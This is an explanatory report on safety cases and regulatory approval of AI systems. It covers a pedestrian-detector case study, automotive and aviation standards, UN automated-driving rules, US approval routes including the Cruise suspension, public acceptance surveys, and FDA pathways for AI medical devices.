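
The requirement on sequences is inconsistent, because its text sets the minimum at 99 percent but the table of results uses 97 percent. With the monitor, SMIRK achieved 97.7 percent, which meets the figure in the table but not the one in the text.

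The tests of the whole system also support a weaker claim than the top-level one. A scenario counted as passed if the car started to brake, even if it then hit the pedestrian, as it did in two of the 25 scenarios without random changes. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. A second of full braking would have reduced its speed by several metres per second, so the brakes probably took effect too late. The team had also reduced 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25. Even if the 50 pedestrian tests were a random sample, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of failures to brake at about 6 percent.

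Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining limits. Simulated scenes contain only what somebody puts in them, so the detector encountered very few of the objects that a real camera might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. To their credit, they published enough detail for outsiders to find these faults, since averages alone would have hidden the problem with the construction worker.

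### Where software standards stop fitting

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when its hardware works and its code does what the programmers intended. The standard's approach to software also relies on traceability, which neural networks lack, and on measuring how much of the code the tests have run. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a test on a single image can run nearly every line and still provide almost no evidence of how the network will handle other images.

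ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers the hazards that remain when everything in a car works as designed. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system or narrow its use. They then test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. It requires evidence about unknown scenarios without prescribing how to get it, which is probably unavoidable in a standard for many kinds of system.

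ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies these ideas to learned components in mass-produced vehicles. It covers poor outputs as well as design errors and random hardware faults, and focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of deep neural networks. The final draft has separate clauses on assurance arguments, on using numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, and on analysing a dataset for safety problems as engineers would analyse a machine. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard, and now lists it as "to be revised".

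UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an assessment by people independent of the developers, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It also calls for measurements during operation that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For SMIRK, one such measurement would be the share of real pedestrians that the monitor rejects, broken down by clothing.

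ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in all kinds of safety functions, including those in factories and trains. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods are sufficient. Because it is a technical report, it describes options but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them.

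These documents differ in what they ask about explainability, but most of them concentrate on evidence of performance.

| Document | Status | What it asks about explainability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Published | No general requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Published | No general requirement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, to be revised | Its scope asks for evidence of "the absence of unreasonable risk" and does not mention explainability |
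| UL 4600 | Published | No general requirement |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, without requirements | Lists the degree of transparency and explainability among the risk factors |
| AMLAS | Published guidance | Calls interpretability a "soft constraint", which counts as a safety requirement only if "clearly linked to safety outcomes" |
| EASA's AI guidance | Issue 02 published, formal rules proposed | Separate objectives for developers and investigators, and for users |

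AMLAS seems to have the most sensible wording on interpretability. If a doctor needs to see why the program flagged a scan in order to catch errors, interpretability becomes a safety requirement, and the developer has to show that the explanations help. Explanations that nobody uses to prevent harm don't belong in the safety case. SMIRK gave interpretability medium priority and, because its network offers no explanations, met the requirement partly by choosing simple accuracy measures that an assessor could follow.

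### Aviation, the strictest case

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, makes the most detailed demands for explainability. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) summarises EASA's March 2024 guidance as covering systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). The guidance divides explainability into two kinds. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for the engineers who build and approve the system and for investigators after an incident. Operational explainability is for pilots, controllers and other users while the system is running.

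EASA's explainability objectives require an applicant to first identify who needs an explanation and why. Users should receive information that is understandable, relevant to their task and timely. A pilot with four seconds to avoid another aircraft, for example, can use a marker on the display but not a list of Shapley values. The objectives also include measures of the system's confidence, checks that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, and recordings for investigators. These mostly serve predictability, so the explainability objectives do not amount to a ban on opaque models.

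EASA's other main idea is a W-shaped development process, which adds a second V to the usual one because engineers have to verify a learned component twice. Cima and colleagues describe the steps. For a camera that detects other aircraft, they would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the detector from those for the whole aircraft.
2. They collect and label images that meet those requirements, and keep separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
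3. They fix the measures of success and the types of network to try, then train the networks and choose one.
4. They test the chosen network on the final set and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test it again there, for accuracy as well as for speed and memory use.
7. They check independently that the team used the right data correctly throughout, and then verify the requirements for the whole system.

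The rules about data in steps 2 to 4 are strict because, if engineers try 20 networks on the final test set and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that testing several models on that set can invalidate the guarantee, unless the engineers control the testing carefully.

None of this is yet a complete route to approval. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which defines a development process for learned components in aircraft. According to Tan, it was still a draft in October 2026, and its target date is 31 December 2026. EASA has proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. These are generic, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect them to the existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More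 AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the regulator was moving towards requirements for particular domains. EASA's slides for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, show that it also plans a third issue of its guidance during a phase that runs to 2027.

Under an approach developed in work sponsored by the US regulator, an applicant would show that a product has three "overarching properties": its specification captures what people intended, the product meets the specification, and any additional behaviour is harmless. The aim is to avoid prescribing a process. The first and third properties are very hard to show for a neural network, because it has no complete specification and engineers can't trace its behaviour to particular parts.

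### Arguments written to persuade

The developer usually writes the safety case, and writes it to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to do this will notice the evidence for their conclusion and overlook the rest.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in 2009 an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

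One remedy is to make people look for counter-evidence. Hawkins and colleagues want a separate team to collect verification data that exposes realistic ways to make the model fail, and to hide the details from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to handle those particular examples without correcting the general weakness. Some safety engineers also write "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, into the safety case and leave each one visible until somebody has answered it. For SMIRK's monitor, a useful defeater would have been "the monitor rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data", which a reviewer could have tested in an afternoon with the team's existing results.

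Another remedy is to fix the pass criteria before the results are known. Tan did this in a trial of AI-assisted design for part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the calculation did not meet the precision criterion set in advance. The stress criteria therefore did not pass, and Tan referred them to an engineer's judgement. The trial was a small demonstration run by its own author. With SMIRK, this rule would have required someone to decide whether the limit was 97 or 99 percent before seeing the score of 97.7.

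### Confidence that nobody can quantify

A safety case may combine a failure rate from a test, a proof about the controller and an expert's opinion that the data cover the domain. Nobody has a reliable way to turn these into one probability that the top claim is true. Suppose the case rests on ten claims, and an assessor is 95 percent confident in each. If doubts about the claims are independent, the assessor should be about 60 percent confident that all ten hold. If the doubts share a cause, such as a single team that overlooked wheelchair users, confidence in all ten could be as high as 95 percent. The shared cause could also mean that the original estimates were all too high. The 95 percent for a claim like "the data cover the domain" is also little more than a guess.

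Researchers have proposed many formulas for combining such judgements. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that the formulas can give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually supported a formula with an example where it gave a sensible answer, rather than testing it against real outcomes.

The usual reply is that a safety case doesn't need a single number. Engineers can quantify the claims that rest on samples, give reasons for the others, and let a reviewer see which are weakest. This is reasonable, and probably the best anyone can do for now, but an approved safety case is not evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or for any other rate that its tests could not support.

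Lee and colleagues think AI weakens the traditional safety case more fundamentally, because the method relied on fixed specifications and well-understood components. Many of their reasons concern general-purpose models, which can show new abilities after release and may be changed by a supplier without notice. A pedestrian detector with fixed parameters and a single task avoids both problems, but its safety case still depends heavily on the claim about data coverage.

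### Who checks the case

Developers often choose and pay the people who assess their safety cases. An assessor who rejects too many cases may lose business, and one who depends on the developer for information sees mainly what the developer chooses to show. The Nimrod inquiry found that the safety case's independent adviser, a separate company under contract to the Ministry of Defence, had failed to do its job properly.

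Verification can be independent to different degrees. In the SMIRK project, engineers from a separate company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in developing the network. This is much better than having the developers test their own work, but Infotiv was a partner in the project and its engineers are among the paper's authors. The companies involved were also very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, so Borg and colleagues had to remove most of the record of who had contributed what, which they accept weakens the work. SMIRK's brake exists only in a simulator, and companies will probably be even more cautious about a real one.

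Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine each safety case, and that a shared registry store the approved versions so that overseers can compare systems and trace changes. A registry would make it harder for a developer to quietly loosen a requirement between versions. It would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their assessors, so the fees would need to come from another source, such as a levy on the whole industry.

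### Whether safety cases find faults

There seems to be no controlled study of whether developers find more faults by writing a safety case than by spending the same effort on testing. The evidence is mostly individual cases, and it is mixed. The Nimrod's safety case missed a fatal hazard. SMIRK's helped its team find some omissions. In a formal inspection of the requirements, reviewers read the document separately, then compared notes, and added two missing requirements, one on pedestrians' size and one on their appearance. But the team overlooked the results for the construction worker, which bear directly on the appearance requirement.

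A simple experiment would settle whether safety cases help assessors find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in a system like SMIRK, such as a missing group of pedestrians or a limit that changes between documents. They could then give some assessors a full safety case and others only the test reports, and count how many faults each group finds in the same number of hours.

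## Approval and public acceptance of automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related texts that make the safety case the basis for approving driverless cars. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that also includes the United States, Canada and China. The first is legally binding, while the second is a template that each country may write into its own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including "Level 3" systems, which need a person ready to take over when asked.

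Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

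### From the safety audit to the road

Approval starts with the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system (a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks during development, production and use). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that these procedures need periodic internal and external audits. Such audits suit software that changes every few weeks, because an authority can't repeat every test after every update. But they are indirect evidence about the car, since a well-run company can still train a network on data that leave out wheelchair users.

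The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, including types of road, speed limits, weather and lighting, and submits a safety case for driving within it. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible. For a simulator, this means knowing where its results stop being reliable. The authority reviews the case and may ask for demonstrations or more tests.

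Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, according to a British paper from September summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Until these mismatches are corrected, one authority may test something that another accepts without testing.

Each car must carry a recorder that stores safety-relevant data about the automated system. According to Sidley, the manufacturer must make the data retrievable in standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret them. The data should show whether the system or a person was driving, but may not be enough to replay a crash.

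Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report to the authorities. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, driving outside the design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

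Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes because they are more common. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two possible indicators on SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A random crash scored as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving 88 percent of the time when measured by the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83 percent of the time when measured by the time left before a collision. SHRP2 records human drivers, so these indicators may miss failures that only automated driving systems have.

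The rules also assume that the software does not change its behaviour by learning while driving. This makes the cars more predictable, because until the next update, the network on the road is the one the company tested. The Netherlands has proposed handling updates through another audited management system, this one for AI, so that each updated model would not need a new approval. But an audit of procedures would reveal that retraining had made a network worse only if the procedures included the right tests.

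### The competent and careful driver

According to UN News, automated driving must "match or exceed that of a competent human driver". The rules themselves speak of a "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver. Suppose that drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover 10 percent of all miles and cause 40 percent of crashes. The remaining drivers then crash at two-thirds of the average rate (0.6/0.9), and a car with 20 percent fewer crashes than average would beat the average driver but not the careful one. (These shares are invented. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would pass either comparison.)

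An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, included a numerical model of such a driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 72 km/h, the car travels 23 metres in that time. The automated car should avoid any crash that the model driver could have avoided.

The new rules let manufacturers define the careful driver. Under a July proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with data on real drivers, judge its behaviour against what a careful driver would do, or combine approaches, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Waymo and the insurers' institute both had defensible reasons for their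 human injury rates for San Francisco, yet the rates differed by a factor of five. A manufacturer that can choose its own benchmark has an incentive to choose an easy one, so the authority needs the data and staff to challenge the choice.

### No failure rate and no reasons

The UN rules have no equivalent of aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure. Sidley finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, and quotes provisions such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this provision allows no failures at all, and nobody could prove that a system will never fail. In practice, the safety case must show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail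 criteria, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

Regulators have good reason not to set a numerical safety threshold for approval. To show that an automated car is no deadlier than the average US driver, a company would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death, which no company can do before release. Requiring this evidence in advance would either keep every automated car off the road or encourage companies to rely on doubtful extrapolation.

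Without a numerical safety threshold, two authorities can reach different conclusions about the same car. Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer refused approval in one country could obtain it in a more lenient one and then sell the car in both. Governments have set up workshops to make their assessments more uniform, which run until November 2028. As a sensible middle course, authorities could publish the failure rates that manufacturers claim in their safety cases and compare them with reports from the road.

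The published summaries of the rules mention no requirement for a system to explain its individual decisions, but manufacturers do have to explain the system in general. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, says that users must receive clear guidance on how the system works and what its limits are. This guidance helps a person predict when the car will request help, but it doesn't explain why the car braked at a particular moment.

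Regulators may require more of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. In October, Japan proposed reviewing how the rules treat them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper raises three concerns: people can see little of how such a model decides, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. The first concern is about interpretability, while the second is mainly about testing, and engineers can reduce it by keeping the exact inputs and software. The paper suggests discussing possible requirements before drafting any. The group responsible for the next version of the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, and companies will probably have put many end-to-end cars on the road by then.

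The same group will take up several problems that the San Francisco power cut exposed. One British paper suggests possible requirements for how a car should behave when remote staff do not respond. Where a car stops after a failure can affect whether an ambulance gets past, and a Canadian paper proposes that manufacturers list the possible places, such as the car's lane, the shoulder or a parking space.

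### Approval in Europe and the United States

A company can reach the road by very different routes, depending on where it operates.

| Route | Who decides beforehand | What the company has to show | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | A national approval authority | Safety management, coverage of traffic scenarios, credible simulation, reporting in use | 1,500 registrations of a type per year under the small-series scheme |
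| US self-certification | The manufacturer | Compliance with ordinary vehicle standards | None |
| US federal exemption | NHTSA, the road safety regulator | Usually, that the car is as safe without the missing equipment | 2,500 cars a year for a commercial exemption |
| US state permit | A state agency | Varies by state | Varies by state |

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426, which covers many of the same subjects as the new UN text. An amendment of March 2026 added detailed specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver has got out. A draft on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, describes a small-series scheme under which fully automated vehicles can skip certain other approval rules if companies register no more than 1,500 of a type per year. According to the draft, large-scale deployment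 has since become possible, and valet parking is one example of a product that is ready.

A cap on fleet size limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it slows the collection of evidence. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars covers some four million miles a week, or roughly 70,000 miles per car each year. At that rate, 1,500 cars would need more than two and a half years to drive 273 million miles. A cap that rises as the fleet accumulates safe miles would work better than a fixed one.

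In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May. A company can therefore add a driving system to a car with a steering wheel and pedals without federal approval of the software. The United States helped write the global regulation, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't copy the text into US law, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders. The comment period runs until July 2027.

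A car without ordinary controls needs an exemption, because several federal standards are written for cars with a human driver. In August 2025, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to demonstrate a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It also closed an investigation into whether Zoox had been entitled to self-certify the car. When NHTSA reviews an exemption request, it examines the missing equipment more closely than the driving, so a robotaxi without a brake pedal can face a federal review that an ordinary car with the same software would not need.

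US states decide whether automated cars may operate on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, and a second agency decides whether a company may carry passengers. Texas long required very little, but a 2025 law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless service. Companies must state, among other things, that their cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition if the system fails, and they must provide a plan for emergency services. The state can suspend a company that endangers the public. The Texas system is closer to self-certification than to European approval, because the state relies mostly on the company's own statements.

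Congress has tried for years to replace the state rules with a federal framework. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced a new bill of the same name, H.R. 7390, which, according to Sidley, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

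### Investigations after release

Because US regulators require so little approval in advance, they depend heavily on finding faults afterwards. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software.

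No child was hurt in these incidents, so they did not affect the company's injury rate, but a car that passes a school bus 19 times has a repeatable fault, and a child may eventually be in its way. Scenario tests should have found the fault, because stopping for a school bus is one of the most familiar US traffic rules. The case supports the UN rules' broad list of reportable events, since regulators who received only collision reports would have missed it.

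### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows how much regulators depend on what a company tells them. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services in San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected, having counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. A few days later, the fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who died. Cruise disputed this. After one of its cars then collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

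On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but here it caused serious further injuries because it relied on a perception system that had lost track of her.

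Cruise met the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On 24 October, the department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection had interfered. They also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging at the meeting, although more than 100 employees knew of it. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

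The crash alone was weak evidence about Cruise's average safety. The company had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. At Waymo's human benchmark of about 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, an average over all its cities, human drivers would have had about one such crash over that distance, and probably somewhat more in San Francisco, where Cruise did most of its driverless driving. Cruise did more damage by withholding information, because this made all its other evidence less credible. An authority that reads a safety case can check only a small part of it and has to trust that the rest is complete. Audits and data recorders reduce this need for trust, provided that the authority can get the recordings without the company selecting them.

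### Willingness to ride

Surveys find that most Americans are wary of driverless cars, though the numbers depend heavily on the wording. When AAA, the US motoring association, asked drivers in early 2025 how they would feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle, 13 percent said they would trust it, 61 percent said they would be afraid and 26 percent were unsure. A year earlier, 9 percent said they would trust it. The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults in November 2021 whether they would want to ride in a driverless car if they had the opportunity, and 37 percent said they definitely or probably would. The difference between the Pew and AAA figures is not evidence that acceptance has fallen, because Pew did not offer "unsure" as an answer and someone can be curious enough to take a ride without trusting the car.

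In a survey in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70 percent of respondents wanted to be able to tell from the outside whether a car was driving itself. Japan reported the result to the UN in October and used it to support a special lamp for automated cars. A lamp could help pedestrians predict the car's behaviour, for example by warning them that nobody inside will wave them across, but it would not explain the car's decisions.

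### Explanations, predictability and crash statistics

The surveys can't show whether people fear unpredictable behaviour, a lack of explanation or crashes. Experiments have tested parts of this question. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. They drove worse when they heard only the action, and most safely when they heard both, though hearing both also made them feel more negative. The useful messages were facts about the road that drivers could check for themselves, much like the explanations that seem most promising for doctors.

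The timing of an explanation also matters. Du and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, gave 32 people simulated rides in an automated car. People trusted the car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards, although the explanations did not reduce their anxiety. An explanation given beforehand is also a prediction, so the benefit may come from knowing what the car is about to do. A control group that heard only "the car will stop" would help to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the reason. In both experiments the researchers wrote the messages, so they were correct. A car that generates its own explanations may give reasons that have little to do with its path, and trust based on those reasons would be misplaced.

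Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in Tianjin, China, to accept or reject various death rates, attributed either to human drivers or to self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally acceptable. This suggests that good crash statistics help win public acceptance, but that matching human drivers, the minimum under the UN rules, may not be enough.

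### Why a blocked ambulance costs so much trust

The public hardly notices a lower crash rate, because nobody can identify the people who were spared. Waymo's figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, however, there are witnesses, a video and sometimes an identifiable patient.

People may also judge machines more harshly for the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The forecasts concerned matters such as students' grades, with no lives at stake, so the result applies only loosely to cars.

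Some of the distrust is reasonable. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the public treats some accidents as signs that experts don't understand a technology. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had this effect, though it killed nobody. An automated car that blocks an ambulance has a similar effect. Almost any human driver would know to move, so the car's failure to do so raises doubts about what other situations it can't handle, and about every other car with the same software.

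Crash rates don't resolve that doubt because they leave out this kind of harm. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco power cut did not add to Waymo's count of injury crashes. A company that wants the public to weigh such events against its safety record would have to publish their rate per million miles alongside its crash data. Residents could then see whether the events were becoming less frequent, and the fire department could check the company's count against its own.

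## Approval and clinical acceptance of medical AI

US law treats a program that reads scans as a medical device, so a company usually can't sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it. By contrast, a company can put a driverless car on US roads without federal approval of its software. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices, counts 1,614 entries at the update of 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI terms. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, none of the listed devices uses generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that do.

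### Equivalence to an existing device

A device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices count as moderate risk and take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The counts in the table come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*.

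| Route | Kind of device | What the maker has to show | Listed AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already legally sold | "Substantial equivalence" in intended use, technology and test performance | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New type, low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence of its own | 21 |

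Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to an older device that does not use AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI device meets other conditions, such as raising no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA can clear a new product by comparing it with an earlier one, rather than with a fixed failure rate or a human expert, and it may have cleared the earlier product by comparing it with a still older one. Small losses in performance can add up over successive comparisons. In a hypothetical case, if the first program of its kind finds 92 percent of tumours and each successor may do up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, the fifth successor could find only 82 percent. The FDA can prevent this by attaching "special controls" to its De Novo decision on the first device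 of a type, such as a test that every later device of that type must pass.

### Plans for later changes

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again, which suits a hip implant better than an AI model that engineers retrain every few months. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will make them and how it will test the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. The agency's final guidance on these plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plans are still uncommon. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one industry count for 2025 had one.

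The plan's value depends on how well its test detects a drop in performance. If a retrained program finds the tumour in 92 percent of 300 scans that each contain one, the uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a real decline of 2 points. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point would take about 11,000 such scans. Comparing the old and new versions on the same scans takes fewer, because the two will agree on most of them. Even a large test won't show how the program performs on a new scanner if all the stored scans come from old ones.

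### The draft guidance on transparency

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, and much of it concerns what users should know. It recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI, explain what the AI does, describe its inputs and outputs, and report the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limitations. The maker should also check whether the device works similarly well for patients of different sex, age, race and ethnicity. Makers can put the main facts on a "model card", a short standard summary for which the FDA provides an example. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists transparency among the draft's main concerns, along with bias, data quality and the management of changes.

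Nearly all of this information serves predictability. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients can look up how the program performed on elderly patients, and the maker can supply that figure even for a neural network that nobody can interpret. The recommendations are not yet final, and they would not bind makers even if finalized. The FDA previously listed the document as a second-tier priority, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

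### Advice that a clinician can review

Interpretability matters much more for a different group of programs, because it can decide whether the FDA regulates them at all. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
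2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

Under the first condition, all software that analyzes medical scans remains regulated, however interpretable its model is. The same applies to software that interprets electrocardiograms, gene sequences or continuous glucose readings. The fourth condition therefore matters mostly for software that works from patient records, such as a program that suggests a drug based on a patient's age, diagnosis and kidney function.

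According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, software should meet the fourth condition by showing information including the data behind it, whether those data represent the intended patients, the results of clinical validation, and the patient-specific factors used in its logic. The more of a black box the software is to the clinician, the more likely the FDA is to regulate it. An additive model of readmission risk could therefore avoid a review that an equally accurate neural network trained on the same records could not.

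This makes some sense, since a doctor who can check a recommendation against the patient's record is a real safeguard. But the condition concerns what the maker intends, and none of the four conditions requires evidence that doctors catch the program's errors. In the larger experiments on explanations described earlier, doctors often missed such errors. The conditions also don't require explanations to be faithful, so a maker could attach an unfaithful list of "important factors" to an opaque model.

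### The 2026 relaxation

In January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate". The law has not changed, so later FDA leadership could resume enforcement.

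The FDA had a reasonable case for this change. If a patient's infection responds to only one antibiotic, a rule that favours lists encourages the maker to add options that no doctor should choose. However, Arnold & Porter points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The maker will often be the first to decide which options qualify, and a program that wrongly rules out the alternatives will look the same as one that has correctly found the only option. The doctor also no longer sees a second option, which would prompt them to think again.

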